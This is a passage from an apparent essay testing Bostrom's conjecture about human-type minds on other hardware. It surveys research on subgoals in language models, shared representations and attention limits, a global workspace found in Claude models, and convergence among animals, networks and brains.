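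The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, accepts that the assumption is unfalsifiable but defends the method. If a constraint is any psychological factor that impairs performance, then everybody does as well as their constraints allow, by definition. Only claims about which constraints people have can be wrong, and evidence can bear on those. Fleig-Goldstein recommends starting with few constraints and adding more only when they are needed to explain behaviour, because a hypothesis with fewer constraints is easier to refute. Similarly, somebody who believes that all ravens are black until they see a white one will settle on the truth either way, whereas somebody who starts by insisting that some ravens are not black will never discover the mistake if all of them are.

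This may be enough for psychology, but it would make Bostrom's conjecture trivial. If bad habits of memory count as constraints, human minds are optimal given their constraints no matter how they work, and an upload would keep many of the same constraints on its new hardware. To be more than trivial, the conjecture must refer to limits that can be measured without looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Machines are useful here because engineers know how much data and computing power the machines were given.

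### Subgoals and plans in current AI

Griffiths's prediction about data has only partly held up. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, reported that the trained model could pick up a new task from a few examples. Griffiths allows for such cases, as when a system adapts to individual users, who each provide little data and expect it to learn about as fast as a person would. New hardware would not remove this shortage of data, because it comes from the task.

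The use of subgoals seems to fit the prediction less well. Current language models break problems into steps, write out plans and check their own work, despite their computing power. They might do so because they still face limits, because they learned these habits from human text, or because the habits would help almost any mind.

Human text clearly plays a part. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game at first, and both received the same reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. By the end, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Even before this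 training, Qwen checked its results, backtracked from dead ends, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on examples of these habits, written by another language model, before the reinforcement learning. Llama did as well as Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of filler of the same length left it at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Further training on mathematical web text, selected for the same habits, also brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and here human text was one way to start the habits.

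Reward still affected which habits lasted. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoals and working backwards. Subgoals did persist when the examples combined them with backtracking alone. Later in its training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts in words and just tried one solution after another. Countdown is a small puzzle where trying a solution takes little computation, so from the planning example we would expect subgoals to be dropped. But these results come from one game and two small models, and training on harder problems, where subgoals should help most, might strengthen them instead.

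Planning can also arise without human text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent seems to form plans in its internal activity. It changes them when they prove infeasible or conflict with one another, and it can develop several in parallel. The researchers expect the plans for the boxes to determine the plan for the agent's own movements, since moving the boxes is the hard part. Dividing the problem this way resembles using subgoals, but involves no words. This is evidence that imitation of human text is not the only explanation for such planning. However, the agent's computing power was also limited, so the result does not show that a mind without such a limit would plan in the same way.

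On hard enough problems, there is little practical difference between a strategy that helps because some limit remains and one that helps minds in general. The number of possible plans can grow exponentially with their length, and such growth soon exceeds what any realistic computer can handle. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes a related result by Camara. Choosing the best combination from a very large set can be intractable, but the problem may become tractable if it separates into parts. This gives a computational reason, independent of neurons, for "narrow bracketing", people's habit of making each choice on its own. Griffiths is right that a mind with enough computing power would need no subgoals, but for the hardest problems it may be impossible to build such a mind.

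Some written steps may also serve as memory. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), also about training models to reason, tracks a habit of summarising, in which a model writes down which subtasks it has finished and what remains. Other steps become unnecessary with training. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) teaches a language model to backtrack and to use this skill to search for solutions. It then trains the model on what the search found, so that the model answers better without searching. People do something similar when they practise, but each person has to practise separately, whereas engineers could copy the improved model.

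The use of language between AI agents is harder to interpret. Agents built on language models usually exchange messages in words, although two copies of the same model could in principle exchange their internal states directly. Models with different weights may encode those states differently, but they have all been trained on human language, which people can also read. Words could therefore remain a common standard even between machines with fast links, much as Bostrom expected modules to standardise.

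Distance could also make communication slow again. Griffiths suggests that an autonomous space probe would face many of the same limits as a person, because it has little power and a slow connection to Earth and has to draw its own conclusions from the data it gathers.

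## Why people can attend to only a few things at once

Most people can talk while they walk, but hardly anyone can do two sums in their head at once. Mental arithmetic needs cognitive control, the ability to override habits in order to pursue a goal, and nearly all theories in psychology assume that people can carry out only one such task at a time. Working memory, which holds what a person has in mind, has a slightly larger capacity, estimated at between two and seven items.

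Psychologists used to explain the limit by comparing the mind to a computer with a single central processor. The Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen doubts this comparison, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, because a brain with billions of neurons ought to manage two small sums at once. He and other researchers have a different explanation. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues trace the limit to shared representations, which are patterns of activity that a network uses for several tasks. Doing such tasks at the same time can make them interfere with each other, so cognitive control makes people do them one at a time. On this view, control responds to the limit rather than causing it. If that is right, a mind on a computer could have the same problem.

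### How tasks collide

An experiment Shaffer published in 1975 shows why a single central processor is a poor explanation for this limit. After a little practice, participants did reasonably well at repeating aloud what they heard while typing a text they saw. But even after long practice, they found it almost impossible to type what they heard while reading a text aloud. Both conditions used the ears, eyes, voice and hands. In the first, however, repeating required only the sounds of words and typing only their spelling, whereas in the second each task required both sounds and spelling.

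Musslick and colleagues reproduce the problem in a very small network. Its input is a coloured word, such as GREEN in red ink, and its output is either a spoken response or a button press. The four tasks are to say the colour, say the word, press the button for the colour, and press the button for the word. In the compact version, one group of hidden units (units between input and output) represents the colour, another represents the word, and both groups connect to both kinds of response. If there are only two colours, four hidden units are enough.

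If the network has to name the colour aloud while pressing the button for the word, the two tasks interfere even though their inputs and responses are different. The network has to activate the word to press the right button, but the word is also connected to the spoken response, because the network can read aloud. So "green" competes with "red" for the spoken answer. Giving each task its own group of hidden units removes this conflict and lets the network do two tasks at once, but it requires eight hidden units instead of four.

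The conflict gets worse as a network becomes more versatile. Suppose a network has six kinds of input and six kinds of response, arranged in two matching circles, and each input connects to a run of neighbouring responses. Two tasks can run at once only if they have different inputs and different responses, and neither task's input connects to the other's response. The table gives the largest number of tasks that can run at once when all tasks with the same input share one group of hidden units.

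| Responses each input connects to | Tasks the network can do | Most tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 |

If every task had a separate group, the network could do six tasks at once in every row, but it would need up to 36 groups instead of six.

Musslick and colleagues found the same steep decline in networks with up to eight inputs and eight responses. They also found it in larger networks, with up to 50 of each, whose connections were evenly spread. Extra layers between input and output seemed to make the decline worse, because tasks could interfere with each other in more places. Networks did better when the overlap was concentrated on a single response.

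Even a network the size of a brain may have room for only a few tasks at once. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014) simulated networks with 10 to 1,000 tasks, assuming that tasks with overlapping pathways conflict 75% of the time. When each representation served a fifth of the tasks, the best policy in their more realistic model was to run fewer than 14 at once, however large the network was.

This result depends on sharing growing with the network, since a fifth of 1,000 tasks is far more than a fifth of ten. If the network in the table doubled to twelve inputs and twelve responses but each input still connected to only three responses, it could do six tasks at once instead of three. A larger mind could therefore do more in parallel if it kept its sharing local. Feng and colleagues also found limits of 10 to 30 tasks over a wide range of settings, well above what people manage. They suggest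 that their simplified model leaves out other sources of interference. That is plausible, but sharing alone has not reproduced the human limit of one.

### Why share at all?

Sharing makes learning faster. For a simplified network whose units only add up their inputs, Musslick and colleagues derive

t² ∝ kQ/M,

where t is the number of training steps needed to learn all the tasks, M is the number of tasks that use the same input, and Q is the largest number of tasks the network can do at once. The constant k depends on such things as how fast the network adjusts its weights. With 16 tasks per input, a network that shares everything (Q = 1) learns four times as fast as one that shares nothing (Q = 16). A network that can do four tasks at once learns only twice as fast.

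They then checked whether sharing also speeds up learning in more realistic networks. Before training, they varied how similarly the networks treated related tasks, testing 100 networks at each of 40 levels of similarity. When the tasks had all their input features in common, a stronger initial bias toward sharing was correlated with faster learning (0.86) and with worse performance on two tasks at once (−0.80). When the tasks had no features in common, the bias did not speed up learning but still made it harder to do two tasks together. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the tasks have something in common, as most tasks involving the same ball or word do.

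Shared representations also help the network with new tasks. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) reviews earlier machine learning research on this benefit. For example, someone who already recognises balls can learn to kick one without relearning what a ball looks like.

Practice can make tasks share less of their representations. When Musslick and colleagues trained networks on one task at a time, the representations for tasks with the same input had an average correlation of 0.77. Training that included doing conflicting tasks together reduced this to between 0.34 and 0.42. People also learn to do some tasks automatically after long practice, which according to the theory happens through a gradual move from shared to separate representations.

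The best amount of sharing therefore depends partly on how scarce learning time is, a limit that Griffiths traces to short lives. A machine with plenty of data and time could train a separate pathway for everything it does often, but it would still need shared representations for new tasks, which it cannot practise in advance. *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* reviews wider evidence that people's limits are a sensible response to dilemmas like this, which arise in any neural network.

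All this shows that sharing is enough to cause a bottleneck, but not that it causes the human one. Musslick and colleagues acknowledge that many experiments support a central bottleneck, and a brain could have both a central bottleneck and one caused by sharing.

### A small stage for many specialists

Workspace theory addresses a different problem: how specialised parts of a mind can work together on something new. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many processors, for vision, movement, language and so on, that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small shared store, the global workspace, connects them. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes three steps: some information enters the workspace, the workspace combines and processes it, and the result goes out to the processors. Because the workspace holds little, the mind has to select what enters, and this selection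 is attention.

The alternative to a common workspace is to connect every specialist directly to every other. A hundred specialists would need 4,950 two-way links, but only 100 links to a common workspace. The workspace saves wiring, which matters most in a brain. It also reduces translation, because each specialist has to handle only one common format, and this advantage would remain on any hardware.

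However, a common format does not explain why the workspace should be small. Musslick's account may help explain it. Every specialist can read a representation in the workspace, so the representation is shared about as widely as possible. If the workspace held two unrelated contents at once, they would interfere wherever a specialist needed only one of them. The two theories differ on whether control itself has a limited capacity, but both imply that widely shared information has to be handled one item at a time.

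The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the brain activity associated with the theory's workspace. When a person notices a stimulus, the activity it causes suddenly grows after about 250 milliseconds and spreads across many regions. They call this ignition. If the person misses the stimulus, the activity stays local and dies away. While one content occupies the workspace, others may have to wait hundreds of milliseconds or may never enter.

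### Workspaces in machines

Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built artificial networks in which specialist modules competed to write to a workspace of limited capacity that all of them could then read. On a range of visual reasoning tests, these networks did better than networks whose parts communicated in pairs. A narrow channel can therefore help even when the hardware allows a wider one. But the researchers took the design from theories of the brain, so the result doesn't show that machines would arrive at it by themselves.

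Evidence on that point comes from Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic. Nobody designed these models to have a workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for one by trying to identify which internal activity a model can put into words.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers, h. For layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

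J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

which measures how much a small change in activity at that layer alters the activity in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that the result reflects what the activity generally does and not its role in one sentence. Combining J_ℓ with the weights that turn final activity into words gives one direction of activity for each token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of the activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can make up between them.

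They then tested, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for five functions and three structural features that one would expect from workspace theory. Layer positions in the table run from 0 at the input to 100 at the output.

| Signature | Main result |
|---|---|
| Report | The model thought of an item, such as a sport. Swapping its direction for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
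| Deliberate control | Told to think of citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, the model had "orange" in its J-space |
| Silent reasoning | Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answered 6 instead of 8 after a swap of "spider" for "ant". Such swaps worked in 70% of two-step questions |
| Flexible use | One swap of France for China changed the answers about capital, language and continent. Across many concepts, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials |
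| Selectivity | After a swap of Spanish for French, the model called a Spanish passage French but went on writing in Spanish |
| Position | Workspace-like content appeared only in layers from about 38 to 92 |
| Capacity | About 25 directions were active at once, and they explained less than 10% of the variation in activity |
| Broadcast | Later parts of the network amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |

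The first result is the least surprising, because the method picks out activity that influences words, but the method did not guarantee the other results. Gurnee and colleagues also split their representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7% of its variation, and a part outside it, which held the rest. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger outside part.

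When researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a wide band of layers, the model could barely answer two-step questions, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text or pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test. It also did much better at school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Pencil and paper similarly help people work through a long sum despite the limits of working memory.

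Gurnee and colleagues also measured capacity by having the model read lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held about six of the words read so far across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, it soon held nearly the whole family of 80 animal words, including some not yet listed. The model seemed to be representing the single idea "animals" with many words. When the list switched to colours, the animal words disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

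In the test closest to doing two sums at once, the model could think about two concepts together, even at the same token, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept in mind.

Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the work, call the finding a landmark but see several gaps. They had objected that the first version did not show ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. The early layers reflected the proportions, while the later ones settled almost entirely on one country. This resembles ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache still think the evidence is incomplete. They also say that performance drops only moderately when the model does two tasks at once, and note that a model's activity passes through the layers only once per token, whereas loops in the brain can sustain a thought.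 Both are leading proponents of the theory, so they are well placed to spot such gaps but are not neutral about whether it is right.

The method has weaknesses, some of which Gurnee and colleagues point out. It detects only concepts with a one-token name, and it may miss content in the early layers. The researchers also found no clearly separate specialists for the workspace to connect. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* presents a small example on an open model.

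### Convergence, inheritance or a loose analogy

A language model may have a workspace because the design is useful in both brains and machines, or because of the text it was trained on. People write about one topic at a time, and keeping track of the current topic helps a model predict their next word, so colours may have replaced animals because of how people write lists. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so that later training did not create it, but the human text the model had already learned from could have. They suggest that the workspace may be made of words because the model can produce only words, and that a system that also moves a body might have a less verbal one.

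Interference between tasks can arise without training on human text. It appeared in Musslick's small networks, which saw only made-up stimuli, and it follows from the way the connections overlap. Inheritance from human text is more plausible as an explanation of the workspace itself. A good test would be to look for a workspace in a network trained on something people did not write. Other evidence that different learners reach similar solutions is also relevant.

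The swaps make it hard to dismiss the whole resemblance as a loose analogy, because they show that a small part of the activity has wide effects on reasoning while routine processing continues without it. The resemblance is weaker for the human feature at issue, the limit on how many things a person can attend to at once. A language model can also draw on its internal activity at any earlier token, so it can turn to something else and come back without losing its place, whereas the contents of human working memory fade within seconds. There is decent evidence, then, that a common format is useful in more than one kind of mind, but much less evidence that a mind has to be limited to as few things at once as a person is.

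### Using a second copy

Musslick's trade-off applies within a single network, which must either share representations and do its tasks one at a time, or use separate ones and learn more slowly. A designer who can copy a trained network avoids this choice by training one network with everything shared and then giving each copy a different task. By the formula above, training on 16 tasks with the same input would take a quarter of the time that separate pathways need, and 16 copies could then do all the tasks at once.

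Using copies of a compact network need not take more hidden units than separating the tasks. Two copies of the compact colour-and-word network have eight hidden units, the same as the version with a group for every task. In the larger example, with three responses per input, two copies can do all six tasks at once with 12 groups, while separate pathways would take 18. However, each copy has connections it is not using at the time.

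A computer can save even more by keeping one set of weights in memory and running several separate streams of activity through it, because tasks interfere through their activity and not through the stored weights. A brain does not separate memory from computation, so running a second stream would require a second brain.

Copies also avoid the delay that people experience when they switch tasks. Musslick and colleagues attribute part of that delay to activity left over from the previous task, and a copy that stays with its task has no such leftover activity. The better design might then be a group of identical minds that each attend to one thing, rather than a single mind that attends to one thing after another.

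Copies would still have to do some tasks one at a time. Two copies that share a body cannot speak different sentences at once, and a decision that depends on both their results has to wait until something combines them. If a hundred copies report to one decision-maker, it has to choose which reports to consider, so the bottleneck returns. Copying helps most with independent tasks, such as doing two separate sums. On such tasks, people are limited less by their number of neurons than by having no way to run the same trained brain twice.

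## Evidence that different learners reach similar solutions

An octopus's eye works much like a person's, although the two evolved separately and differ in their physiology. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* gives this as an example of convergence. Distantly related animals can evolve the same solution because they face the same problem, in this case the need for detailed visual information. If minds converge as eyes do, human-type minds might be the best design on any hardware, and Bostrom's conjecture would be wrong. The workspace-like activity in language models could be an example of such convergence, unless the models learned it from human text.

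### Clever animals with different brains

The lineages of mammals and corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, split about 320 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*. Corvids lack the layered cortex of mammals, but they and parrots often do as well as primates on cognitive tests. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* mentions jays that plan for the future, African grey parrots that form abstract concepts and New Caledonian crows that use tools. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* also mentions analogical reasoning and insight into the mental states of other birds.

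However, researchers have often tested a species on its speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food hiding in scrub jays. *Crows Rival Monkeys* therefore takes seriously the objection that these abilities are separate adaptations and not signs of general intelligence. This objection matters here because a human-type mind has a broad range of skills. A better test is to give one species many different tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* did this, and found that ravens performed about as well as adult great apes in similar tasks. The researchers take this as support for a general and flexible system, but warn that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and that the species may just happen to differ little in the skills tested.

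Cuttlefish are a much more distant comparison, since their lineage split from that of vertebrates over 550 million years ago. Their brains are organized differently and have no hippocampus, the structure mammals rely on to remember events, but they still seem to remember how they learned something. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which a cuttlefish learns that the same cue leads to different outcomes in different settings. After a delay, it has to choose between cues that look identical. The training is balanced so that habit alone doesn't help, and the animal has to recall where and under what conditions it learned each rule. Cephalopods are also fairly unsocial, so learning and memory do not seem to require a complex social life.

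These animals make it unlikely that such abilities are peculiar to the mammalian brain. But each of them has one brain in one body, has to find food to run it, and cannot copy its memories into another animal. They should converge whether human-type minds are best everywhere or only under the limits of nerve cells. If convergence is 80% likely under both views, then by Bayes' rule observing it does not change the odds between them.

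### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Artificial networks escape several of these limits, so convergence among them would tell us more. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, even those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. They argue that this shared representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, much as networks receive only photographs or captions of them.

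Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which items each network represents as similar. In a made-up example, there are six items, each with a picture and a caption. A vision model receives only the pictures, and a language model receives only the captions. The table shows each item's nearest neighbour in each model.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
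| Lemon | Tennis ball | Frying pan | No |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Racket | No |
| Racket | Frying pan | Tennis ball | No |
| Frying pan | Racket | Lemon | No |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | Yes |

The models agree on two items out of six, which gives a score of 0.33. Models that picked neighbours at random would agree one time in five. In general, with n items and k neighbours for each, the score is

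the average over all items of (number of shared neighbours) / k,

and chance gives k/(n − 1). Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, so chance was about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks were more like one another. They then compared vision models with language models that had learned only from text. The better a language model predicted text, the more often it and the vision models represented the same items as similar. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics, and more detailed captions increased the match. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, roughly sixteen times chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

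They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Up to a constant, the learner does best if it sets the similarity of observations a and b to

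log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If rain and umbrellas each turn up 10% of the time, they would coincide 1% of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 5% of the time, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only reports will both arrive at this number, as long as each event produces exactly one picture and one report, and no two events produce the same ones.

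Real data don't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a picture that could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can converge only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information.

### How much of the convergence is real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On CKA, a common measure that compares all the similarities in a collection at once, the score for two unrelated networks rises as their width increases relative to the number of items. Depth also matters, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Increasing the depth of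 both networks from 12 layers to 48 raises the number of comparisons from 144 to 2,304, which makes a close match by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures, repeating the comparison many times, and counting only similarity above the level this produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

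Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In the table, both models pair the cat with the dog, but only because there is no other cat. If we added a thousand cats, the vision model might choose one in the same pose and the language model one of the same breed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this on real data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, which is below one in a million, but it means the models agree on almost none of the closest neighbours. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours.

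Koepke and colleagues also found that longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. With these longer captions, image and text models agreed 83 to 92% as well as two vision models did on a measure dominated by broad structure, but only 51 to 58% as well on a measure that counts the full ordering of similarities. The tendency for more capable language models to match vision models more closely has also weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones that did better on reasoning tests matched vision models less closely than the earlier trend predicted, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

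Two later papers disagree about whether the evidence shows that networks share a global structure as well as local neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues connected all the items into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which items were linked in different models. Stronger models agreed more on these links, but the trend faded as the researchers also required the links' lengths to match. They concluded that networks do share a global structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

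Shi and colleagues also think that the correction for lucky matches can go too far. The chance level for the best of many layers can rise with model size, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger collection and so make the test finer. That is true, but when Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, agreement fell much less, so fine differences between image and text models seem to be real.

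The evidence that holds up after these objections concerns broad categories. The similarity is a real finding about networks that had no pictures in common, but it only weakly supports the idea of a single best mind, because nearly any useful mind has to tell apart categories as different as cats and frying pans.

Some of the similarity may also come from how people build networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found more similarity between untrained models (0.864 on CKA) than between trained ones (0.612). If these scores are reliable, training made the models less alike, and much of their similarity came from their shared architecture. However, the comparison is less secure than it looks, because network width can inflate CKA scores.

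*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that would apply even to perfect scores, which is that similarity measures cannot solve the "disjunction problem". If the same internal pattern occurs for horses and for cows seen at dusk, it might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent horses-or-cows-at-dusk. If two networks shared the pattern, comparing the pattern's neighbours in each would not tell us which. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is.

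### Networks and brains

Researchers compare networks with brains mainly by prediction. They show people images or play them speech, record their brain activity y, and give the same material to a network with internal activity x. They then fit weights W so that

ŷ = Wx

comes as close as possible to y, and measure the correlation between ŷ and y on material they did not use for the fit. Networks trained to recognise objects or predict words do well at this, even though nobody trained them on brain data.

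*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that larger and more broadly trained networks should match brains better if both are approaching the same representation of reality. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) tested some of these factors with DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. Larger versions better predicted activity in the higher regions of the brain. Also, the farther a region lay from the first visual area of the cortex, the later in training the network came to predict it (a correlation of 0.91).

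But the choice of images also mattered. Models trained on photographs of everyday human scenes predicted the brain better than models trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. The researchers suggest that this is because brains learn from everyday scenes and not from the other kinds of image. The match therefore depends partly on shared experience, and a mind in a data centre might have very different experience.

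Prediction is also a weak test of similarity. The fit has many adjustable weights, and Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can inflate the scores and that the test may fail to identify the networks that really resemble brains. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues for stricter tests, such as whether a model reproduces the pattern of agreement between different people's brains. It also checks how much researchers could predict from the sound of the speech alone.

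A network can perform well without closely matching a brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained one version of a language model to keep its match with brain activity and another to lose it. The second predicted activity in language regions substantially worse, so the architecture alone does not guarantee the match. In the memory task of Beyh and colleagues, the networks that predicted brain activity were not the ones that performed best.

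### The dispute over grid cells

For a while, grid cells looked like the best single example of convergence between brains and machines. These nerve cells, discovered in rats about twenty years ago, fire whenever the animal stands at a point on a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported that an artificial agent trained to navigate had developed units with similar patterns. Such an odd solution would be unlikely to appear twice by accident.

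Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that networks of this kind produce grids because of choices their designers make. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the long exchange that followed in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*. Much of it concerns models that had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire at one location. The designers gave these cells an unusual profile, with a peak of activity surrounded by a dip. Real place cells don't fit this profile well, and many profiles that are more realistic produce no grids. Some researchers also suspect that the units in Banino and colleagues' agent are no more grid-like than smoothed noise. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* also reports that the results often depend on specific settings.

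Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for special settings is fatal, since the brain might use the same ones. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. They conclude that grid cells do emerge, in theory and in many simulations, when a network must do path integration, tell many positions apart, and work under biological constraints such as low firing rates that cannot fall below zero.

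Bostrom's conjecture also depends on whether neurons are scarce. Dorrell and Whittington find that when there are more neurons than positions to tell apart, plain place cells are best, whatever else the network has to do. Ten place cells can mark ten positions, while combinations of ten on-off cells can mark up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But combinations are harder to read and update, so they are worth using only if cells are scarce. Grid cells are an excellent solution to that shortage because they combine high capacity with easy updating, but a larger machine might not have the shortage.

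This is an example of the conjecture, although it comes from simplified models of one small system. More hardware would not always end the shortage. Doubling a floor's length and width quadruples the number of positions, so a mind with more cells and a larger territory might still benefit from grids.

The same grid pattern can appear in systems that track position differently. In rats, cells that combine a grid pattern with a direction of movement seem to update the animal's estimate of its position. In standard networks trained on path integration, cells with striped patterns do the updating, each tracking movement along one direction. Such a network can keep track of its position without its grid cells.

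### From similar representations to similar minds

Even perfect agreement between representations would leave most of the human-type mind unexplained. The overlap score depends only on which items a network treats as similar, not on what the network does with them. Two systems could therefore represent the world identically and differ in their motives, or in whether they have any sense of self.

Learners with similar representations can also have different architectures. The vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared have no bodies, and engineers can copy everything they have learned. If such models share a representation with people, a system can have that representation without having a single body or private memories. Convergence might even help designs unlike ours, since parts with compatible representations should be easier to join.

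Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks. A system with one purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality, and they expect this to matter more if energy or computing power becomes scarce. Some of the successful minds in Bostrom's scenario are single modules of this type, which the hypothesis does not cover.

Models might also be similar because they learn from human data. Biologists have to rule out a common ancestor before they call a similarity convergence, and language models have something like a common ancestor in the text that people have written. Vision models learn mostly from photographs that people took of things that interested them. Koepke and colleagues expect broad agreement between models when their training data come from the same internet. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human reasoning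 and favour designs that suit the available chips, so models might grow more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Animals are independent of us but share our limits, so they can't show by themselves that a human-type mind would be best without those limits. Language models can't show this by themselves either, because although they lack some of our limits, they are not independent of us.

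### Where machines and people differ

*Convergence Without Understanding* describes language models as sharing a representation of their input while differing in how they reason. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas are alike while the systems for planning and movement differ greatly between species. On this view, minds are more likely to converge in how they represent input than in how they reason or act on it. This gives some reason to doubt that human-type minds are best under all conditions. If they were, we would expect capable machines to become more human in their methods as well as their categories.

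Machines also have different strengths and weaknesses from ours. Language models need to train on far more words than a child hears, but they don't lose track of earlier text as people do. Some of the Go programs whose moves look alien to experts learned only by playing against themselves.

Machines' strengths are better evidence for the conjecture than their weaknesses. A machine that needs too much data may just be an unfinished design, and later versions may need less. But when a machine does something well that people cannot do, because memory or computing power is more readily available to it, that is a difference we would expect if the conjecture were true. These examples concern particular skills, though, so a Go program that plays unhuman moves is not evidence that a whole mind would work better with an unhuman design.

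*Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, by contrast, found that agents trained by reward learned a human-like mix of two strategies: heading straight for the goal and following known steps from place to place. The agents also developed a separate module for each strategy, which nobody had designed in. They weren't trained to imitate human text, so this looks more like real convergence. But navigating towards a goal is a task that people and agents share, and the result doesn't tell us what the agents would do if they could copy themselves or read one another's memories.

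### A test that would tell the two views apart

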